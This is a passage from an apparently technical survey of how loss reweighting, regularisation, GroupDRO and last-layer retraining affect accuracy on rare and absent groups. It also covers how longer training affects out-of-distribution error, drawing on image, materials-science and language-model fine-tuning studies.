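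This explains the timing well, but the simplified model has only labels and no inputs, so it can't predict accuracy on new examples. It also shows that reweighting can't make up for missing classes, even with early stopping. If two classes have no training examples, the singular value for telling them apart is zero, so the model never learns to distinguish them at any finite weight. Similarly, in the two-example regression problem, the third parameter is zero after both two steps and a hundred.

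Early stopping also has a drawback, because longer training can improve accuracy on inputs like those in the training data. Soudry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Its error on held-back images fell from 12.4% at epoch 50 to 8.9% at the end, although it had fitted every training image long before then. Meanwhile, the validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, because the network became more confident in its remaining mistakes. A developer who stopped when the validation loss began to rise would have missed most of the improvement in accuracy.

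Early stopping does not reliably make reweighting worthwhile either. Zhai and colleagues point to benchmarks built from real applications, where reweighting methods did not significantly outperform ordinary training even with early stopping.

### Preventing an exact fit

Another response is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss. A strong enough penalty stops the model from fitting every example exactly. Training then has to trade off errors between examples again, and the loss weights affect that trade-off. The regression problem shows how strong the penalty has to be. The penalty is half the sum of the squared parameters, multiplied by the strength in the first column.

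| Penalty strength | Final parameters, equal weights | Final parameters, A weighted 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| 0.01 | (0.98, −0.97, 0) | (1.00, −0.99, 0) |
| 1 | (0.40, −0.20, 0) | (0.87, −0.43, 0) |

The weights make almost no difference with the weak penalty and a large difference with the strong one. But with the strong penalty, the equally weighted model predicts 0.4 for example A instead of 1. The third parameter is zero in every row because the penalty can only keep it at its starting value.

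Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks with squared loss. If a regularised, reweighted network has an average training loss below a small number ε, its outputs differ from those of an ordinary, unregularised network by at most a constant times √ε. Regularisation therefore can't make the loss weights matter much unless it also makes the fit to the training data noticeably worse. For the logistic loss, they prove that a network with small training loss gives the same labels as a fixed classifier that doesn't depend on the loss weights, except on inputs close to that classifier's boundary.

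Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on squared parameters restored some of the weights' effect in their image classifiers. They did not see this with dropout, another common form of regularisation, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They pointed out that a developer who has calculated that an example should count ten times as much would also have to find the penalty strength that produces this effect, which the theory of importance weighting does not specify.

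Using a smaller model also prevents an exact fit. Developers sometimes keep most of a trained network fixed and retrain only its last layer, which may have far fewer parameters than there are examples. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies how to choose loss weights in this situation. Having fewer parameters than examples may partly explain why rebalancing the last stage helped Yang and colleagues on datasets with spurious features, though not on those with absent attributes.

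### Changing the loss instead of the weights

A further group of methods lets the model fit everything but changes which of the perfect fits it reaches. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, compare three ways to adjust the loss on an example:

adjusted loss = ω × log(1 + e^(ι − Δ × u))

Here ω is an ordinary weight, ι is an amount added to the score inside the loss, and Δ is a factor that multiplies the score. All three can differ between classes. Kini and colleagues prove that for linear models on separable data, ω and ι have no effect on the final direction. A weight is equivalent to adding a constant, and any constant becomes negligible as scores grow. The effect of Δ doesn't fade, because it grows in proportion to the score.

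In the limit, the ratio between the two classes' factors sets the ratio between their margins. If the developer in the one-input example wants harmful messages to have three times the margin of benign ones, the loss on harmful messages needs a factor one third as large. The cut-off then settles at 0.25 instead of 0.5. Early in training, though, the smaller factor slows learning on harmful messages, as a smaller weight would. Kini and colleagues therefore combine Δ with ι, which counteracts this early effect.

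They tested these losses on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. Accuracy on a balanced set of images was 71.9% with ordinary training and 72.6% with weights. It was 80.8% with added amounts, 79.6% with factors and 80.8% with both. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers tuned the three adjusted losses on the same images they used to measure accuracy. The added amounts also did better than the theory for the end of training suggests, so the networks may not have trained long enough to reach that limit.

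Wang and colleagues keep the weights but replace the loss's exponential tail with one that falls like 1/u, where u is the score. A weight of 100 then changes 1/u to 100/u, which is the same as dividing the score by 100, and this effect doesn't fade as scores grow. In tests on imbalanced image data, their weighted loss beat the usual weighted loss by up to 9 percentage points. With early stopping, the advantage was statistically significant on only one of the two datasets.

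Their theory also changes the right weight. In the setting they analyse, where one class has R times as many examples as the other, good performance requires a weight of roughly R³ on the rare class instead of R, or about 1,000 instead of 10 when R = 10. With a weight that large, the weighted training loss is no longer an unbiased estimate of the loss in use.

These losses affect rare cases, but they still need examples of them. Kini and colleagues' theorem requires at least one example of each class, and Wang and colleagues assume the support condition. The span argument also still applies. When a linear model is trained with any loss that depends on the score, each update is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. A different loss changes only the multiples, so the third parameter in the regression problem would still never move.

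When a feature does occur in the training data, a new loss can change the answers in an empty cell. One example is a version of the earlier additive moderation model that blocks any message with a positive score. Trained on the three filled cells, the model reaches its widest margin when the starting value, the amount for harmful content and the amount for disguised form are in the ratio −1 : 2 : 0. Harmless role-play scores −1 on this scale and passes.

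Suppose the developer, worried about disguised attacks, triples the margin for disguised harmful messages. The ratio becomes −1, 2 and 2, and harmless role-play scores +1, so the model blocks it. If the developer instead triples the margin for plain harmful messages, the ratio becomes −1, 4 and 0, and harmless role-play passes. All three versions classify all 1,000 training messages correctly, so the developer can't use training error to identify the one the company wants.

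## What has research on spurious features shown about rare and absent cases?

Researchers have often tested reweighting on image and text datasets in which a spurious feature usually accompanies the label, so that one group is very small. Reweighting can greatly improve accuracy on a rare group, but usually only if the developer also stops the model from fitting every training example or discards some examples from common groups. Fewer experiments cover groups that are absent from the training data, and the same methods usually help little there.

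### Waterbirds, CelebA and GroupDRO

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds by pasting birds from one photo collection onto backgrounds from another. They put 95% of each kind of bird against its usual habitat. The training set has 3,498 land birds on land, 1,057 water birds on water, 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land. For CelebA, they trained models to predict whether the person in a portrait has blond or dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training portraits show blond men, so a model that labels every man dark-haired makes few mistakes. In their third test, MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Words like "never" are common in the contradictions, which makes them a spurious feature.

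The same paper brought GroupDRO to large neural networks. Instead of the average loss, GroupDRO minimises this:

worst-group loss = the largest, over all groups, of the average loss on that group's training examples

During training, the program keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data under three training regimes.

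| Training regime | Dataset | Ordinary training | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings, full fit | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on parameters | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With default settings, every model classified at least 99% of each training group correctly, so GroupDRO had almost no loss left to reduce. It still helped on Waterbirds, but not on CelebA. The other two regimes kept the models from fully fitting the training data. To do this, the penalty had to be 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times the default on CelebA.

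Both changes made ordinary training much worse on the rare groups of the two image datasets. A model that can't fit every training example must get some wrong, and the average loss rises least if those come from a small group. GroupDRO keeps the model from concentrating its errors in a small group, but with early stopping it lowered average accuracy by one to three points.

Giving a small group more weight also does not add examples to it. With the strong penalty, GroupDRO's accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group.

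### Larger models and memorised exceptions

A year later, Sagawa and colleagues varied model size instead of the penalty, using loss weights that balance the groups. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. As the networks grew, training error fell to zero, but worst-group test error rose above 60%, even though average test error fell. On Waterbirds, a small model had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, while the best model with no training errors had 42.4%.

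They explain this by counting exceptions. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 training examples follow the spurious feature and 100 don't. Suppose also that the core feature is noisy, so a rule based on it gets 20% of the examples wrong. A large model can fit all 1,000 examples in either of two ways:

- use the spurious feature and memorise 100 exceptions
- use the core feature and memorise 200 exceptions

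If training favours the solution with fewer exceptions, the model will use the spurious feature. It will then classify its 100 memorised examples correctly but fail on new ones of the same kind. Loss weights don't change how many exceptions each feature needs, but subsampling can. If the developer keeps only 100 of the 900 common examples, the spurious feature still needs 100 exceptions, but the core feature needs only 40.

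Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with many noise features, which let the model memorise individual examples. The widest-margin solution has the smallest parameters, and each memorised example makes the parameters larger. Their squared size grows with the number of minority examples if the model uses the spurious feature, and with the total number of examples if it uses the core feature. The theorem covers an extreme case in which the majority makes up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples. A sufficiently overparameterised model then gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong, while a model without noise features can get less than a quarter wrong.

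Their simulations show the effect at a more ordinary ratio of majority to minority examples. With 3,000 examples, 90% of them from the majority group, worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. Large models no longer did worse when the groups were equal in size or when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise.

Subsampling also worked on the real images. On CelebA it kept only 3.4% of the training data, yet a large network trained on this subset had an error of 15.1% on the worst group, blond men. The best reweighted network, trained on the full set, had an error of 25.6% on that group. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

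Memorising a rare group is easy because a few examples share many properties by chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers a yes-or-no property that is unrelated to the label and present in half of all examples. The chance that n rare examples all have the same value for this property is 2^(1−n), or 1 in 512 for the ten plain harmful messages in the moderation example. If a network can compute 10,000 such properties, the ten messages will match on about 20 of them by chance. About half of the plain benign messages would also match on each of those properties, but almost none would fit a rule that required all 20. The network could therefore classify all ten harmful messages correctly without using their content.

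*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found signs of memorization inside trained networks. A small set of neurons strongly affected accuracy on the rare training examples but had very little effect on the common ones.

The order in which a network learns features may add to the problem. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network trained on data where the label depends on a combination of two inputs, and a third input matches the label in most examples. It proves that gradient descent prioritises the third input. A rule based on that input alone classifies these majority examples correctly but gets every minority example wrong.

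### Does simple balancing match the more complex methods?

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or not toxic, with mentions of gender, race, religion or sexuality as the spurious feature. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 combinations of settings and ran each combination five times.

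Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets, was 73.5% for ordinary training, 78.4% for oversampling the rare groups, 78.8% for subsampling the common ones and 80.5% for GroupDRO. GroupDRO's lead came entirely from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0%, compared with 69.6% for oversampling. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI because negation words appear in only a small part of the data.

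Oversampling needed carefully timed early stopping. Its best run on Waterbirds stopped after 3 epochs out of a possible 360, while the best subsampling run stopped after about 175. Limiting the comparison to models with weak regularization and no early stopping lowered average worst-group accuracy by 12 points for oversampling and 10.3 for GroupDRO, but only 1.5 for subsampling. This fits the theory that loss weights lose their effect as a model fits its training data.

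Idrissi and colleagues point out that oversampling with early stopping is itself a kind of subsampling. If a group has N examples and training draws from it k times at random, the expected number of different examples drawn is:

different examples drawn = N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^k)

In the moderation example, balanced sampling draws about 333 plain benign messages per epoch. After one epoch, the classifier has trained on about 280 of the 900 plain benign messages, and on each plain harmful message about 33 times. After ten epochs, it has trained on about 880 of the plain benign messages, so balanced sampling no longer resembles subsampling.

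Some of the reported gains come from choosing the right model rather than from training it differently. Every method in the comparison used a validation set with group labels to choose its settings and stopping point. Using average validation accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. With group labels for this choice, ordinary training scored 85.5% on Waterbirds, far above the 60.0% in the 2019 experiments. A developer who knows which rare group to measure can therefore improve accuracy on it before changing any loss weights, but needs examples of that group to measure it.

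### Retraining only the last layer

A network with poor accuracy on a rare group may still have learned the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with a method called Deep Feature Reweighting. Despite its name, it changes how much the network relies on each internal feature, not how much each training example counts:

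1. Train a network normally on all the data.
2. Discard its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group.

"Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations" reports the effect of retraining only a network's last layer, using data balanced across groups. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. The earlier layers were unchanged, so they must already have contained the features that distinguish the rare groups.

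Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, then retrained the last layers of networks trained with GroupDRO and other balancing methods. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% and GroupDRO 90.6% before this step. Afterward, ordinary training scored 91.1% and GroupDRO 90.0%. Across six datasets, no balancing method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once the last layers were retrained. Most of GroupDRO's advantage came from how its last layer used the features, rather than from better features.

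These results are good news for rare groups, but they don't show that weights can replace data, because the held-out sets contained new examples of those groups. Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out examples worked much better than reused training examples. The method also has limits even with suitable data. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined it on medical data and found that retrained models could still rely on spurious features.

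### What happens when there are no exceptions at all?

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of birds on the matching background. When the share is 100%, two of the four groups have no examples. They tested each network on normal images and on images with the background replaced by plain grey.

| Birds on matching background in training | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
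|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network trained without exceptions could recognise the birds almost as well as the other networks could, but its predictions followed the background when the bird and the background conflicted. Some of its ability to recognise birds probably came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds, because all these networks had first trained on it.

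A second experiment used networks without that head start. Each image in the Dominoes datasets has a handwritten 0 or 1 on top, which is easy to recognize, and a harder picture below. The harder picture is a 7 or 9 in one dataset, a coat or dress in another, and a car or truck in the third. The lower picture determines the label, and the researchers controlled how often the upper one agreed with it.

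When the core and spurious features always agreed in training, worst-group accuracy was 0% in all three versions. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each network's internal features, using a balanced set of images. The classifier recovered the core feature with high accuracy for digits and clothing, but not for cars and trucks. When the two features disagreed in 1% of the training images, the same method worked well in all three versions. In the hardest version, cars and trucks, the network therefore learned a usable core feature when such images were rare but not when they were absent.

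Even the successful recoveries used examples from the missing groups. The networks contained the right information, but the original training data did not train the last layer to rely on it more than on the easy picture.

The additive moderation model described earlier shows why two empty cells are worse than one. With one cell empty, the three filled cells determined the model's starting value and its amounts for content and form. If the training data contained only plain benign and disguised harmful messages, the data would determine only the starting value and the sum of the other two amounts, and any split of that sum between content and form would fit equally well. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's scores on Waterbirds are close to a bird score plus a background score. This may be why the earlier model that combines separate contributions did fairly well with one Waterbirds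 group missing.

### Attributes that never occur in training

In the large comparison by Yang and colleagues, some test datasets contained attributes that were entirely absent from training, such as new backgrounds or new subtypes of an animal. The table shows worst-group accuracy for three of these datasets and for CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays in which some groups are rare but none is empty.

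| Method | CheXpert (rare groups) | NICO++ (absent) | ImageNetBG (absent) | Living17 (absent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.7% | 35.0% | 76.8% | 27.7% |
| Loss weights | 73.7% | 25.0% | 76.8% | 27.7% |
| Oversampling | 74.3% | 30.6% | 77.7% | 31.4% |
| GroupDRO | 74.7% | 31.1% | 76.4% | 31.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 75.8% | 38.0% | 74.4% | 26.3% |

On CheXpert, all four methods gained more than 30 points. On the other three datasets, some scores rose and others fell, all by small amounts except for a 10-point drop with loss weights on NICO++. Another form of last-layer retraining had the best average over those three datasets of any method in the main comparison, at 48.0%, compared with 46.5% for ordinary training.

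In these runs the methods had no information about attributes, so they balanced the labels instead. On ImageNetBG and Living17, weighting the loss gave exactly the same result as ordinary training, presumably because the labels in those datasets are equally common, so every weight was 1.

Yang and colleagues describe the difference by splitting the probability of a label into three factors:

P(label | input) = P(core | label)/P(core) × P(attribute | label, core)/P(attribute | core) × P(label)

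The first factor is the evidence from the core features. The second is above 1 if the attribute is more common with this label than overall, as a water background is with water birds. The third is how common the label is. Balancing the data brings the second factor close to 1 and makes the third equal for all labels, so it can correct for spurious features and uneven labels. For an attribute that never occurs in training, the second factor is zero divided by zero. A model can then succeed only if its core features also happen to work with the new attribute.

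Even successful balancing has a drawback. Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a label's predictions that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across labels. For example, a moderation classifier that catches more of the plain harmful messages may also flag more harmless ones.

### Fixing one shortcut can strengthen another

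Waterbirds has a single known spurious feature, but real data usually have several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. Each image also has a city or country background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other.

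Suppose a developer knows about the backgrounds and gives equal weight to all four combinations of car and background. Predicting from the background is then right on only half of the weighted data, while predicting from the object is still right on 95% of it, so training now strongly favors using the object. Li and colleagues found that across a range of methods, including ones designed to remove shortcuts, less reliance on one feature often came with more reliance on another.

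Removing both shortcuts requires images in which neither the background nor the object matches the class, and these make up only 0.25% of the training set (1 in 400). With a third independent shortcut of the same strength, only about 1 image in 8,000 would have no matching shortcut. Each additional shortcut therefore makes it more likely that the training set contains none of these most useful images.

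Li and colleagues also found an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set do. When the researchers added a watermark to every validation image, a standard network's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, while its accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. A network trained on images with altered textures, to reduce its reliance on texture, gained 52 points on cartons. But this network started with lower overall accuracy and lost less of it (17.3 points), so the comparison doesn't prove that the texture method strengthened the watermark shortcut.

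Larger datasets did not remove the problem. Models trained on hundreds of millions of web images still scored 12 to 16 points higher on cartons when the watermark was present. One of those web collections also contained watermarked cartons.

### Which groups should a developer balance?

The group with the lowest accuracy isn't always the right one to reweight. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained 306 models on four datasets to study the choice of groups. In the chest X-ray experiments, the label was fluid around the lungs, the spurious feature was a pacemaker and the third attribute was the patient's sex. The presence of a pacemaker matched the label for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other.

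A model that relies on pacemakers will probably be less accurate for one sex on new patients. Balancing the data by sex, as a developer might do in response, left the link between pacemakers and the label unchanged because the two sexes were already equally common. Across the four datasets, using groups like these made results worse than ordinary training in 10 of 16 experiments. Groups based on both the label and the spurious feature worked much better. Depending on the groups, mitigation changed AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, by between about −0.08 and +0.07.

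Balancing the groups that showed an accuracy gap was often not the best way to close it. For the groups defined by the third attribute, accuracy on the worse-off group averaged 70.5% with ordinary training, 69.4% when the methods balanced those groups, and 77.9% when they balanced combinations of the label and the spurious feature.

Alloula and colleagues explain these results by measuring how close each weighting brings the training data to the test distribution. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Before weighting, the divergence is 0.527. Balancing by the third attribute doesn't change it, balancing by label and spurious feature reduces it to 0.113, and balancing all eight combinations reduces it to zero. Lower divergence was associated with better test results, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. All eight combinations occurred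 in the training data. If one had been missing, no weighting could have reduced the divergence to zero.

Newer methods need less detailed knowledge of the groups. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) weight the data without group labels so as to improve performance on a small group-labelled set. Their method outperformed earlier ones that used as many group labels or more. They also showed that balancing the groups exactly is not always best. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) cites this finding in its study of how group proportions in the training data affect results.

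Omitting a group from GroupDRO's list of groups can hurt performance on that group. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that any set of two or more groups contains at least one group for which, if it is omitted, either ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups or some optimal GroupDRO solution does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training would. This doesn't mean that every omitted group suffers, but GroupDRO gives the developer no direct control over performance on any of them.

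Gourabathina and colleagues propose a method that needs no group labels. It finds the held-out examples where a trained model gives the correct label a low probability, identifies the internal features they share, and adjusts the model's scores only along those features. It had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets, and on intensive care records it beat ordinary training by 6.1 points. The method can find a rare group that nobody has named, but only if the held-out data contains examples of it.

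## When does longer training make errors outside the data worse?

Longer training lowers a model's error on its training data and usually on new inputs of the same kinds. On other kinds of input, the error may keep falling, level off or rise. Reweighted models, for example, can lose accuracy on a rare group unless training is stopped early. The most systematic evidence on inputs with no training examples comes from materials science, where researchers can remove every compound containing a certain chemical element from the training data and still have the right answers to test the model against.

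### Leaving an element out of the data

In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict formation energy, the energy a compound absorbs or releases when it forms from pure elements. They used three databases of computed energies, with about 76,000, 146,000 and one million materials. In each task, they held out every material that contained a certain element, contained an element from a certain row or column of the periodic table, or had a certain value on one of three measures of crystal symmetry. They trained on the rest and tested on the held-out materials. This gave more than 700 tasks with at least 200 test materials each.

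The models ranged from boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, to a language model that reads descriptions of crystals. The most accurate on ordinary test data was ALIGNN, a neural network that treats a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds. The main measure was R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average true value)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the test average scores 0. Worse models score below zero.

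The models scored well on most tasks. On the database of 146,000 materials, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on 85% of the tasks that left out one element, and boosted trees did so on 68%. ALIGNN also scored above 0.95 on every task that left out one space group, the finest of the three symmetry classes. It scored 0.95 to 0.97 on the tasks that left out the whole fourth, fifth or sixth row of the periodic table.

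Each of these tasks has an empty cell like the one in the moderation example, so the models' information about the missing element must have come from elsewhere. ALIGNN and the tree models describe an element by properties such as its row and column in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons. If iron is missing, the training data still contain its neighbours, manganese and cobalt, which have similar properties. A model that gave each element an arbitrary code could not use this similarity. The language model, which starts from element symbols as text, did worst on most of the missing-element tasks.

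A good description can work even with little data. Li and colleagues built a dataset of about 1,200 structures containing only the six elements from chromium to copper. Boosted trees scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on whichever element was missing from the training data, compared with 0.93 on ordinary test data.

The main failures were hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. Some scores for hydrogen and fluorine were below zero. The number of training examples left after removing an element did not explain which elements failed.

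### Absent from the data or outside the representation

To explain the difference, Li and colleagues distinguish two meanings of out-of-distribution (OOD). A test set is statistically OOD if some attribute is distributed differently than in training, which is true of all their tasks by design. It is representationally OOD if its examples lie outside the region that training examples occupy in the model's internal representation.

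They tested for the second kind in three steps:

1. Take the representation of each material from the trained model and project it onto a two-dimensional map.
2. Estimate how densely training materials cover the map at the position of each test material.
3. Count a test material as representationally OOD if the density there is below 0.001.

When the training data contained no magnesium compounds, the training materials still covered 76% of them. When it contained no oxygen compounds, 87% of them lay outside the covered region, and R² on these was close to 0. R² on the oxygen compounds inside the region was above 0.9. So a model can do poorly on a task on average but still predict some of its inputs well, and the coverage test separates those inputs from the rest without using their labels.

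The same test changes the interpretation of an earlier result. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported that generalisation to out-of-distribution materials emerged as models and data grew. In one example, models trained on materials with fewer than five elements were tested on materials with five or more. Li and colleagues found that 92% of the materials with five or more elements lay inside the region covered by those with fewer. Error on them fell steadily with more data, with no sudden drop.

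Density predicts error only on average, and some materials in dense regions still had large errors. The map depends on the trained model, so a developer can't draw it before training. In the moderation example, harmless role-play is statistically OOD by construction, but whether it is representationally OOD depends on the features the classifier has learned.

### Errors that fall and then rise

Li and colleagues also measured error during training. They trained boosted trees, which add new trees in each round to correct the remaining errors, on data without fluorine compounds. Error on fluorine compounds fell for about 20 rounds and then rose for the rest of training, while error on materials without fluorine kept falling. The pattern was similar when they left out oxygen or hydrogen. In tasks where the test materials lay inside the region covered by the training data, more training reduced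 both errors.

More data had a similar effect. When the researchers increased the training set from 10,000 to 1,000,000 materials from the largest database, none containing hydrogen, ALIGNN's average error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold. Its error on other materials kept falling, so the model had enough capacity to use the extra data. The journal version, published in *Communications Materials* in 2025, also concludes that more data or longer training had limited or adverse effects on the hardest tasks.

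When ALIGNN trained on 1% of the available materials, its errors on hydrogen compounds clustered around zero. When it trained on all of them, the errors were larger, more spread out and mostly positive, meaning that it usually predicted energies that were too high. The researchers then trained a second model to predict the errors of a boosted-tree model. For hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, the corrections depended much more on a compound's composition than on its structure. This suggests that the boosted-tree model had learned a relationship between composition and energy that holds for most elements but not for these three. More data of the same kind reinforced that relationship. The researchers call this overfitting to the training domain, but they haven't identified its root cause.

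A biased model can still be useful for ranking. ALIGNN's predictions had a correlation with the true energies of 0.7 for hydrogen compounds and 0.9 for oxygen compounds. A linear correction might remove much of the bias, but a developer would need some compounds with known energies to fit it.

A small invented example shows how one training run can either help or hurt. A linear model has two inputs, and the target in the training data is their sum. The inputs are independent with an average of zero, but the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second only 0.1. Both parameters start at zero and should end at 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss, the distance each parameter still has to go is:

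distance after t steps = (1 − 0.1 × variance of the input)^t

This distance shrinks by 10% per step for the first parameter and by 0.1% for the second. Suppose the model then receives the input (1, 1), where the second value is ten times its usual size. The right answer is 2 if the training pattern continues there, or 1 if the second value has no effect.

| Steps | Average squared error in training | Error if the right answer is 2 | Error if the right answer is 1 |
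|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.024 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.009 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | below 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In the first 50 steps the model mostly learns about the first input, which helps in both cases. After that it learns almost entirely about the second input, which helps only if the pattern continues. As with the two moderation rules, you can't tell from the training error which column applies. Hydrogen and fluorine behaved like the last column, and most other elements behaved like the one before it.

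### More epochs in language models

Language models can show the same rise and fall during supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model to reproduce example answers. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) used a card game as one of their tests in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. The model must combine the values of four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test.

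One model had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50. Its accuracy under the new rule kept rising until around checkpoint 140, then declined while its accuracy under the old rule kept improving. The loss on new hands under the old rule was still falling, so this isn't overfitting in the usual sense, and early stopping based on that loss would have missed the peak.

Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern with a broader set of mathematics examples. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 59.7 to 62.5 on mathematics benchmarks between its OOD peak and the end of fine-tuning, while its average on six other benchmarks fell from 55.3 to 51.1. One of the six, a safety benchmark, fell from 74.5 to 70.1. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, raised the average to 54.6.

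More epochs and more data can have different effects on the same kind of model. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to predict how genetic variants lead to disease. Its accuracy on familiar molecular networks rose from about 0.68 after one epoch to 0.90 after 16. On networks absent from the training data, accuracy peaked at about 0.73 after two to four epochs and fell to 0.68 by epoch 32.

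In another task, predicting what proteins do, the researchers kept training to one epoch and increased the number of examples from 4,000 to 20,000. The model's score on two species absent from training rose from 0.11 to 0.22 and then levelled off instead of falling. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because using 20,000 examples also means five times as many parameter updates, and the researchers ran each protein setting only once. But it suggests that repeating examples is riskier than adding new ones.

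In other experiments, more epochs helped. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), researchers trained language models on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. After one epoch, a model with 14 billion parameters generalised poorly to other subjects. Over eight epochs, scores on several benchmarks for coding, science and instruction following dipped and then rose above the original model's. A developer who stopped during the dip would have wrongly concluded that the training data couldn't help with those subjects.

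Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept the number of parameter updates at 51,200 and varied how often each example appeared. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for 128 epochs on 400 examples beat one trained for a single epoch on 51,200 examples by 12 to 26 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Much of this gain probably came from learning to finish answers within the length limit, which the models did 24% of the time after one epoch and 89% after 32. The one-epoch models had underfit a format present in every training example, so this was not a coverage gap. The training data also included mathematics, the subject of two of the three benchmarks.

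Even there, more epochs helped only up to a point. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, had an average accuracy of 8.4% after one epoch, 29.1% after eight and 12.4% after 128. Because the number of updates was fixed, the 128-epoch run also used the fewest distinct examples, so the drop could be due to either more repetition or less variety.

The content of the examples can matter more than the number of epochs. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), more varied prompts in the training data removed failures on reworded instructions, but models trained only on final answers remained unreliable on harder versions of the tasks. Adding intermediate reasoning to the examples improved results on those harder versions. Both changes gave the model information that another epoch on the same data could not have supplied.

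### Longer pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token, or word-piece, in a very large body of text. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. The later checkpoints were better before fine-tuning, but afterward the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion.

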